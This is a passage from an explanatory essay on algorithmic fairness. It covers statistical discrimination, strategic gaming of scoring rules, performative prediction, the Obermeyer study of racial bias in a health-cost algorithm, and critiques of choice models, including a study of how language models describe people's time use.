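In Jung and colleagues' model, groups differ in their opportunities before the court does anything. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that two identical groups can end up with different base rates because of what an employer believes about them. In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training, and an employer who sees only a noisy test result decides who gets a better job.

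The bell curves from the court example can illustrate this, with trained workers in place of guilty people. Suppose the better job is worth 10 to a worker. In both groups, training costs 3 for 10% of workers, 6 for another 40% and 9 for the rest. The employer promotes anyone who is at least 50% likely to have trained:

| Employer's belief about the share trained | Test result needed | Increase in the chance of promotion from training | Value of training | Share who train |
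|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 10% |

An employer who holds the first belief about one group and the second about the other will be right about both, and each year's data will confirm them. The groups differ only because he treats them differently, yet he is fair by the standard of the fixed-data argument, since his estimates are calibrated and he applies the same probability threshold to everyone.

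The employer could end the disparity by promising to promote anyone with a test result above 1, since half of each group would then train. But he would have to make the promise while only 10% of the second group had trained, when a worker from that group with a result of 1 is 90% likely to be untrained. Jung and colleagues assume that the court can commit itself to a rule in advance. Without that commitment, an employer who bases each decision on his current beliefs can leave the second group's training rate at 10%.

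Coate and Loury mainly asked whether affirmative action would end the stereotype. It can, but it can also leave the stereotype in place. Suppose a law requires the employer to promote half of each group. While only 10% of the second group has trained, he has to lower its pass mark to about 0.13, which 97% of trained workers and 45% of untrained ones will reach. Training now raises the chance of promotion by 0.52 and is worth 5.2, still less than the 6 it costs the next 40% of workers. They don't train, so the employer keeps believing the group is less qualified.

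Other models give more encouraging results. In one by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, which Corbett-Davies and Goel mention, separate standards for an under-represented group encourage its members to invest in education and training until the separate standards are no longer necessary. In 2019, Lydia Liu and colleagues examined a similar process, with an institution that keeps retraining its rule on new data. When no single rule can classify both groups perfectly, the process can settle with one group investing less than the other. Separate rules solve the problem if a perfect rule exists for each group, but otherwise the outcome can depend on where the groups started. Subsidising investment helped the disadvantaged group even without perfect rules.

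In related work, Patty and Penn find that hiding applicants' group from the employer can make both the employer and the applicants better off, make both worse off, or help one at the expense of the other.

### Unequal costs of gaming

Training makes a worker more productive, but people can also improve a score without changing what it is meant to measure. Research on this problem, known as strategic classification, usually models a firm that publishes a rule and people who then decide whether changing their data is worth it.

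Suppose applicants whose true credit score is at least 60 will repay a loan. Wealthier applicants can afford to inflate their scores by up to 20 points, for instance by moving money between accounts, while poorer applicants can afford only 5. The bank sees only the inflated scores:

| Bank's threshold | True score needed by wealthier applicants | True score needed by poorer applicants |
|---|---|---|
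| 60 | 40 | 55 |
| 65 | 45 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 80 | 60 | 75 |

With a single threshold, the bank can classify at most one group correctly. If it sets the threshold between 65 and 80, it approves some wealthier applicants who will default and refuses some poorer ones who would repay. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2019) found this pattern whenever one group's costs of gaming are higher. They also found cases in which the firm subsidises the disadvantaged group's costs and both groups end up worse off, because the firm can then raise its threshold and everyone has to spend more to reach it. The subsidies in Liu and colleagues' model worked better because they paid for real improvement.

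Smitha Milli and colleagues, also in 2019, drew attention to the burden on creditworthy applicants. If the bank responds to gaming by raising its threshold to 80, a wealthier applicant with a true score of 65 has to inflate it by 15 points to get a loan she would have repaid. The bank's decisions about her group become more accurate because she bears this burden. An equally creditworthy poorer applicant can't afford to inflate her score enough to qualify.

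The bank could fix its mistakes with a threshold of 80 for one group and 65 for the other. This is the same correction as the court's higher threshold for a group whose signals are all too high, and many people would call it unequal treatment. If the bank treats the scores as given, it has no reason to consider separate thresholds, because it can't distinguish an inflated 80 from a genuine one.

### Predictions that change the outcome

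In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed performative prediction, a general framework for such feedback. They describe people's response as a function from the rule to the data it produces, and don't require a theory of why people respond. A rule is stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces.

Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Suppose also that the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. A bank that starts by predicting 4% will see 6% default. If it keeps retraining on the latest figure, it will see 7%, then 7.5%, and eventually 8%, where the prediction is right. Its records will then look the same as if 8% of borrowers would default whatever the bank predicted, although the prediction causes half of the defaults.

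Retraining settles in this example because the response is weak. If the actual rate were 4% plus 1.2 times the prediction, successive rates would keep rising, to 8.8%, then 14.6% and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule. They also distinguish a stable rule from the rule with the lowest error after people have responded, which retraining may never find.

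The bank example has only one stable prediction, so two identical groups that started with different predictions would converge. In Coate and Loury's model, the employer can hold either of two stable beliefs, so an initial difference between identical groups can last. A designer who takes the data as given and has records from only one rule can't tell which situation she is in. To estimate how people respond to the rule, she needs data collected under several rules, or a choice model that predicts what people would do under a new one.

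### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a choice model into a prediction rule and tested it on 1,557 people in Kenya. They were responding to a problem in developing countries, where lenders increasingly score applicants by how they use their phones and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits.

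Participants installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and use of other apps. The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change. In some weeks they paid participants for a single behaviour at a random rate, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent in the evening, and in other weeks they did not pay for any behaviour. They assumed that the effort a change takes rises with the square of its size, so a person keeps changing a habit until one more text or call would take more effort than the payment is worth.

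The online appendix to the latest version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), lists the estimated costs. They imply that paying people one cent per action would lead to roughly 29 extra texts a week but only about 2 extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's call lengths vary, were harder to change than simple averages.

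The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 US dollars, to people whose phone use made the app predict that they had a high income or some other trait. The app used either a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" rule that gives less weight to habits people can easily fake. Some participants saw the formula, with sliders to try out different behaviour, and others did not. In the 2020 version, disclosing the formula reduced accuracy by an average of 23% for the standard rules and about 8% for the robust rules.

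The 2026 appendix gives smaller figures for two particular rules. When the rules guess income, disclosure raises the typical error of the standard rule from $3.57 to $3.88 and that of the robust rule from $3.58 to $3.59. Disclosure hardly affects either rule when they guess intelligence. These figures are predictions from the researchers' own model of behaviour, which makes them weaker evidence than the field comparison. The appendix also tests a cheaper method, which estimates the costs by asking people hypothetical questions. A rule based on those answers would have an error of $3.64 after disclosure, avoiding most of the increase seen with the standard rule.

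The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a rule they understand, and that a model of their incentives can capture the response well enough to improve a prediction. However, it tests only gaming, in which people change the behaviour being measured without changing the outcome being predicted, as when participants sent more texts without becoming richer. In Jung and colleagues' model and in Coate and Loury's, the response changes the outcome itself, as when a person is deterred from committing a crime.

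Other evidence of gaming comes from welfare programmes. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was poor enough for benefits. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In another study, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a later survey.

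### Whether punishment deters

Research on crime supports part of Jung and colleagues' model. In a 2017 literature review, Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better legal jobs. Legal jobs are the outside option in the model, and police raise the chance that an offender is caught. They found much weaker evidence that harsher sentences reduce crime. In Florida, David Lee and McCrary found that offending dropped by only about 2% when young people turned 18 and began to face adult penalties.

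This is less of a problem for the model than it may seem, because the court changes the probability of conviction, not the penalty. People's beliefs about that probability are a more serious problem. Gary Kleck and colleagues surveyed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties in 2005 and found almost no relation between the level of punishment people expected and the actual level where they lived. A court that quietly changed its standard of proof might therefore not affect crime. Hiring more police also mostly tests the effect of the true-positive rate. It gives little information about whether people become less honest when courts convict more innocent people, which is the other half of the gap.

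### How well people read a rule

People may respond badly to a decision rule even when they know it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on applying to college. An algorithm would score the application, and a bar chart showed the exact weight it gave to each part, such as the résumé and the cover letter. Participants had ten hours to divide between the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

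| Version of the task | Participants | Found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part. They fell short by about two hours when the task had two parts and about four hours when it had four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 people gave time to the least important part, where any time was wasted. The researchers suggest that people underestimate large weights and overestimate small ones, much as they do with probabilities in prospect theory, but acknowledge that some may simply have wanted to give every part some time.

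The task took about five and a half minutes and nothing depended on the answer, so it probably overstates the mistakes people would make with a real application. But applicants to a real college or bank rarely see a complete and accurate chart of the weights.

Such mistakes sometimes help a firm such as a bank, as Ebrahimi and colleagues prove, but they can also hurt it because qualified people misread the rule too. Some stop just short of the threshold, and others make no effort because they wrongly think they have already passed or never could. If enough of the people making these mistakes are qualified, the firm makes worse decisions than it would if everyone gamed the rule perfectly. In some cases this is true even if the firm knows about the mistakes and adjusts its rule for them.

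## Data shaped by unequal constraints

People who understand a rule may still be unable to respond to it because they lack money, time or transport. Their records can then look the same as those of people who had more options and turned them down. An analyst who leaves the constraint out of the model will attribute its effects to the person. With a choice model, the analyst will mistake those effects for a preference. For example, if two commuters take the bus and only one owns a car, an analyst who assumes that both own cars will conclude that both like the bus. An analyst who takes the data as given will mistake the effects for a trait, such as good health or a tendency to commit crimes.

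### Medical spending as a measure of need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year in the United States.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with later medical records, for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care will cost in the following year. The hospital automatically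 selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its care-management programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5%, black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A check of whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

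The discrepancy arose because care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and more dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, jobs and children that leave no time for appointments, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill black patients were.

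The study may understate the gap, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, and black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, against 4.9) despite being sicker.

### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what the algorithm had to predict. For each one, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

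| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients. The new algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose.

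The researchers also simulated removing the bias, which raised the share of black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They repeatedly swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

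When the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own records. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the maker agreed to keep working on a better version for a future release.

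NYCLU, a civil-liberties group in New York, identifies the product as Impact Pro and calls the correction partial. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the company Optum as calling the study's conclusion "misleading", because hospitals are also meant to use other information, especially the doctor's expertise. At the hospital in the study, however, doctors' decisions made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

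The consulting firm Milliman (2020) also tested its own risk scores for the same kind of bias. The 84% figure comes from a test on the maker's records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals changed the way they select patients, or whether more black patients got help.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Police records can produce the opposite error, making people appear more dangerous than they are. Suppose 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the first more heavily and catch 40% of its offenders, but only 20% in the second. The arrest rates are 4% and 2%, so a risk score trained on arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky.

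Checking the score against next year's arrests won't reveal the error, because those arrests depend on the same patrols. If the city uses the score to move more officers to the first neighbourhood, and police then catch 50% of offenders there and 10% in the second, the arrest rates become 5% and 1%. The score will appear to have underestimated the difference. A court can't correct for this unless it knows how much more likely police are to record an offence in the first neighbourhood.

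### Fitting preferences to time use

A choice model avoids such errors only if it includes the constraint. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, used one to compare how Americans spend their days with how language models say they would. They took 4,307 people from a national survey and divided each person's day into work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They assumed that each person chooses hours to maximise

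Σ weight × ln(hours)

subject to one constraint, that the hours add up to 24. At the best split, an extra minute is worth the same in every activity, so weight divided by hours must be equal across activities. It follows that

share of the day = weight of the activity / sum of all the weights

The researchers let the weights depend on age, sex, education, earnings, race and whether the person lived with a spouse or partner. They also asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, to divide a day as people with these characteristics would, and fitted weights to the answers. The largest gaps among groups big enough to measure were for black and married people. In the table, a positive number means that the group spends more time on an activity, relative to everything else, than white people or people without a partner:

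| Group and activity | Survey | Range across the five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black, work | 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.16 |
| Black, leisure | 0.16 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| Black, sleep and personal care | 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Married, work | −0.24 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Married, leisure | −0.25 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Married, sleep and personal care | −0.19 | −0.11 to 0.05 |

The formula in the paper can't be quite the one the researchers fitted. They set the weight of "everything else" to zero as a reference point, which in that formula would mean that nobody spends any time on it, but the average is almost six hours. The numbers make sense if the weights are exponentiated, as in the softmax rule. In that case, 0.22 means that the ratio of time spent on work to time spent on everything else is about 24% higher for black people than for otherwise similar white people.

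The result for marriage is also hard to interpret. The prompt printed in the paper includes a person's sex, age, race, education and income, but not marital status. Yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 gave married people clearly less leisure, so the actual prompt may have included more than the printed one.

### Whether the weights are preferences

Because the formula's only constraint is the 24-hour day, it turns any division of the day into a set of weights, much as the trivial estimator turns any behaviour into a reward. The weights, which Qi and colleagues describe as stable preferences, therefore also include the effects of anything else that influences how people spend their time.

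Suppose a woman would like to work 8 hours a day, but no employer near her offers more than 4. She divides the remaining 20 hours in proportion to her other weights:

| | Work | Leisure | Sleep | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours she would choose | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Hours with the job limit | 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| True weight, relative to everything else | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight inferred without the job limit | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

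An analyst who leaves out the limit will conclude that she cares less than half as much about work as she really does. If a full-time job opens up, the analyst will predict that she will keep working 4 hours, when she would work 8.

In the survey, black respondents had a higher weight on work, but this doesn't show that they had equal access to jobs. The researchers dropped everyone without recorded earnings, which cut the sample from 8,548 people to 4,307 and presumably removed most of those without a paid job. A long shift that an employer insists on would raise the weight on work just as a liking for work would. Married people may spend more time on "everything else" because they have children to look after, and the model has no variable for children. The researchers acknowledge that omitted variables can bias the weights.

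Citing the Lucas critique, they also tested whether the weights stayed the same when conditions changed. They changed the mix of people in the sample, or edited some people's ages or earnings, but left everyone's hours as they were. The weights moved less than the coefficients of an ordinary regression. But nobody in the data had to respond to new options, so the test can't show whether the weights would stay the same if the job market changed.

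The study is still useful as a description. The language models misjudged how time use differs by race, and their answers clustered around a few standard schedules, while real people's days varied widely. Newer models may do better. Giving the models findings from published research had mixed results. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between GPT-4o's weights for marriage and those in the survey rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.70 to −0.02. The method for choosing the findings was crude, and for a 53-year-old black man with an advanced degree it retrieved three passages about black teenagers in cities.

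### When deprivation changes what people want

Adding the job limit to the model would recover the woman's real preferences, as long as the limit had not changed them. Philosophers call wants that people have adjusted to what they can get "adaptive preferences". Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this change, which the fox doesn't notice, from deliberately learning to like what one has. He also distinguished it from learning through experience, since adapted preferences tend to change back when the lost options become available again.

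Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have been poor for so long that they stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows called their health bad or indifferent. Widows were particularly deprived, so Sen doubted that they were so much healthier. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village that had no reliable clean water. They did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme gave them information. She concluded that governments should secure certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people ask for them.

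A choice model can measure adapted preferences accurately and still help to preserve them. Suppose an evening class across town is worth 2 units of utility more to a woman than staying at home, but the last bus leaves at six. After some years she loses interest, and the class is now worth 1 unit less than staying at home. An analyst correctly infers this from her choices on evenings when a neighbour offers her a lift. The softmax rule predicts that she would take an evening bus to 27% of classes. The bus company needs 50%, so it doesn't run one. If it had run one for long enough to revive her interest, she would have gone to 88% of classes.

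Distrust of doctors may work in a similar way. Obermeyer and colleagues mention studies that trace some of black Americans' distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A patient who avoids doctors for this reason prefers fewer appointments, so a correct choice model would include that preference, and an assistant that acted on it would book fewer. But the preference depends on which doctors are available. In a trial that randomly assigned black patients to a black or a white doctor, those with a black doctor accepted more preventive care.

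The idea of adaptive preferences is itself risky, because it lets an outsider dismiss what poor people say they want. The philosopher Uma Narayan has argued that women who follow restrictive customs often know exactly what they are giving up, and comply because they would lose more by refusing. Such a woman is choosing the best of her bad options, and her preferences haven't adapted to them. An analyst who overrode her choice without improving her options would make her worse off.

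### Structural causes and individual decisions

Critics object more broadly that a choice model presents disadvantage as the result of individual decisions, even when it represents people's constraints correctly. If a patient stops seeing a doctor after her local clinic closes, the model will describe how she weighs her health against a longer journey, but it won't explain why the clinic closed. Jung and colleagues' model of crime likewise takes people's wages as given.

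Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they abstract away from the society around a system:

- modelling only part of the system in which people want fairness
- reusing a solution in a setting it doesn't suit
- treating fairness as something that mathematics alone can define
- ignoring how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it
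- overlooking the possibility that the best solution involves no technology

Suppose a risk score recommends releasing 60 out of 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow the recommendation to release 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other, and detain everyone else. The score treats the groups equally, but the court releases 54 people from one and 42 from the other. Narayanan (2025) makes the related argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties often have little to do with what happens to people.

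Andrus and colleagues apply the list of traps to AI safety as well. They criticise its formal work for assuming perfectly rational agents. They also say that researchers working on automated cars mostly treat effects on traffic and roads as more features to model, without asking whether cars should be the main form of transport. A better estimate of what passengers and drivers prefer would not answer that question.

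### Who chooses the objective

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) object that common definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's goal for granted. If an employer could predict every applicant's productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit, the result would be fair under those definitions, whatever had made some applicants less productive. The definitions also don't account for inequality outside the decision or within each group.

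They illustrate this with the COMPAS risk scores. In one scenario they lowered black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' scores by a point. In another they kept the actual scores, and in a third they gave the highest score to everyone who did reoffend and the lowest to everyone else. They then estimated how long each person would spend in jail:

| Scenario | Reoffending among high scorers (black, white) | Average days in jail (black, white) | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, all defendants |
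|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 24 days |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 60 days |

From top to bottom, a high score comes closer to meaning the same for both groups, which is Northpointe's kind of fairness. But the racial gap in jail time rises from 12 days to about 23, and perfect prediction more than doubles the spread among all defendants. The estimates rely on the assumption, which the paper describes as strong, that defendants with the same recorded traits but different scores don't differ in other ways that affect their time in jail.

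Kasy and Abebe then use a choice model of the decision-maker to work out whose interests a decision rule serves. Suppose a place in a care programme costs $1,000. A hospital gives places to one group of patients, who each gain 2 units of health, and refuses another group, who would each gain 4. The first decision makes sense only if a unit of health in the first group is worth more than $500 to the hospital, and the second only if a unit in the other group is worth less than $250. The hospital is acting as if the first group's health mattered more than twice as much. Kasy and Abebe treat such implied weights as a measure of each group's social power.

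Applying the method to the institution instead of the people it judges raises the same problems of inference as before. A hospital that wrongly believes spending is a good measure of need would make the same decisions as one that cares less about black patients. The weights therefore show whom a rule favours in practice, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Writing structure into the choice set

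A defender of choice models can reply that structural disadvantage belongs in the choice set. Ticket counts don't record that a woman has no car, and medical bills don't record that her clinic has closed. An analyst can represent both facts in a choice model, then use it to separate what she wants from what she can get and to estimate what removing a constraint would be worth to her. In the job limit example, an extra hour of work would add 8/4, or 2 units of utility, while giving up an hour of anything else would reduce utility by only 0.8.

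Selbst and colleagues similarly advise designers to include at least one social element, such as an institution or a regulation, in their model alongside the technical system. For the risk score, this would mean modelling how judges respond to it.

The reply shows that choice models can represent structure, but analysts often leave it out, as *XChoice* does. Including a job limit in a model also doesn't explain why the limit exists. If employers offer short hours because of what they believe about a group, a designer who wants to change the limit needs to model the employers too. Constraints, like social norms, also need evidence beyond the choices they are meant to explain.

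### What a designer would have to measure

Researchers first need to find out which options people had. In a survey of working hours, they could ask how many hours people wanted and whether employers had turned them down. Health systems could record distances to clinics, waiting times and the reasons for missed appointments. Police forces could record where they patrolled, and researchers could compare arrests with surveys of whether people have been victims of crime. Guessing which options people had is a poor substitute, since robots that assumed the wrong set of options sometimes inferred nearly the opposite of what a person wanted.

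A designer also needs a measure of the target that doesn't depend on the same constraint. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because they had diagnoses and test results as well as bills. Even those health records depend partly on access, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer tests. Inviting a random sample of members for a check-up would show how much illness the records miss.

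Some of the sickest patients may be too ill for extra care to help much, so hospitals may be wrong to assume that the patients with the greatest need benefit most. A hospital with too few places could offer them at random to patients near the cut-off and compare those who were offered a place with those who weren't. This would show who benefits at that level of illness.

Adapted preferences are the hardest to detect, because detecting them requires observing people after their options improve. If people take up an evening bus in the first week, the old timetable was probably stopping them from travelling. If use grows slowly over a year, their tastes may have been recovering, though some people may have heard about the bus late. A one-month trial could miss the recovery.

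Sometimes nobody can collect this information, or a model that included all of it would be too complex to use. Selbst and colleagues argue that in these cases an approximation is as likely to make matters worse as better. When the stakes are high, as in criminal justice, they advise studying what might happen before introducing a system.
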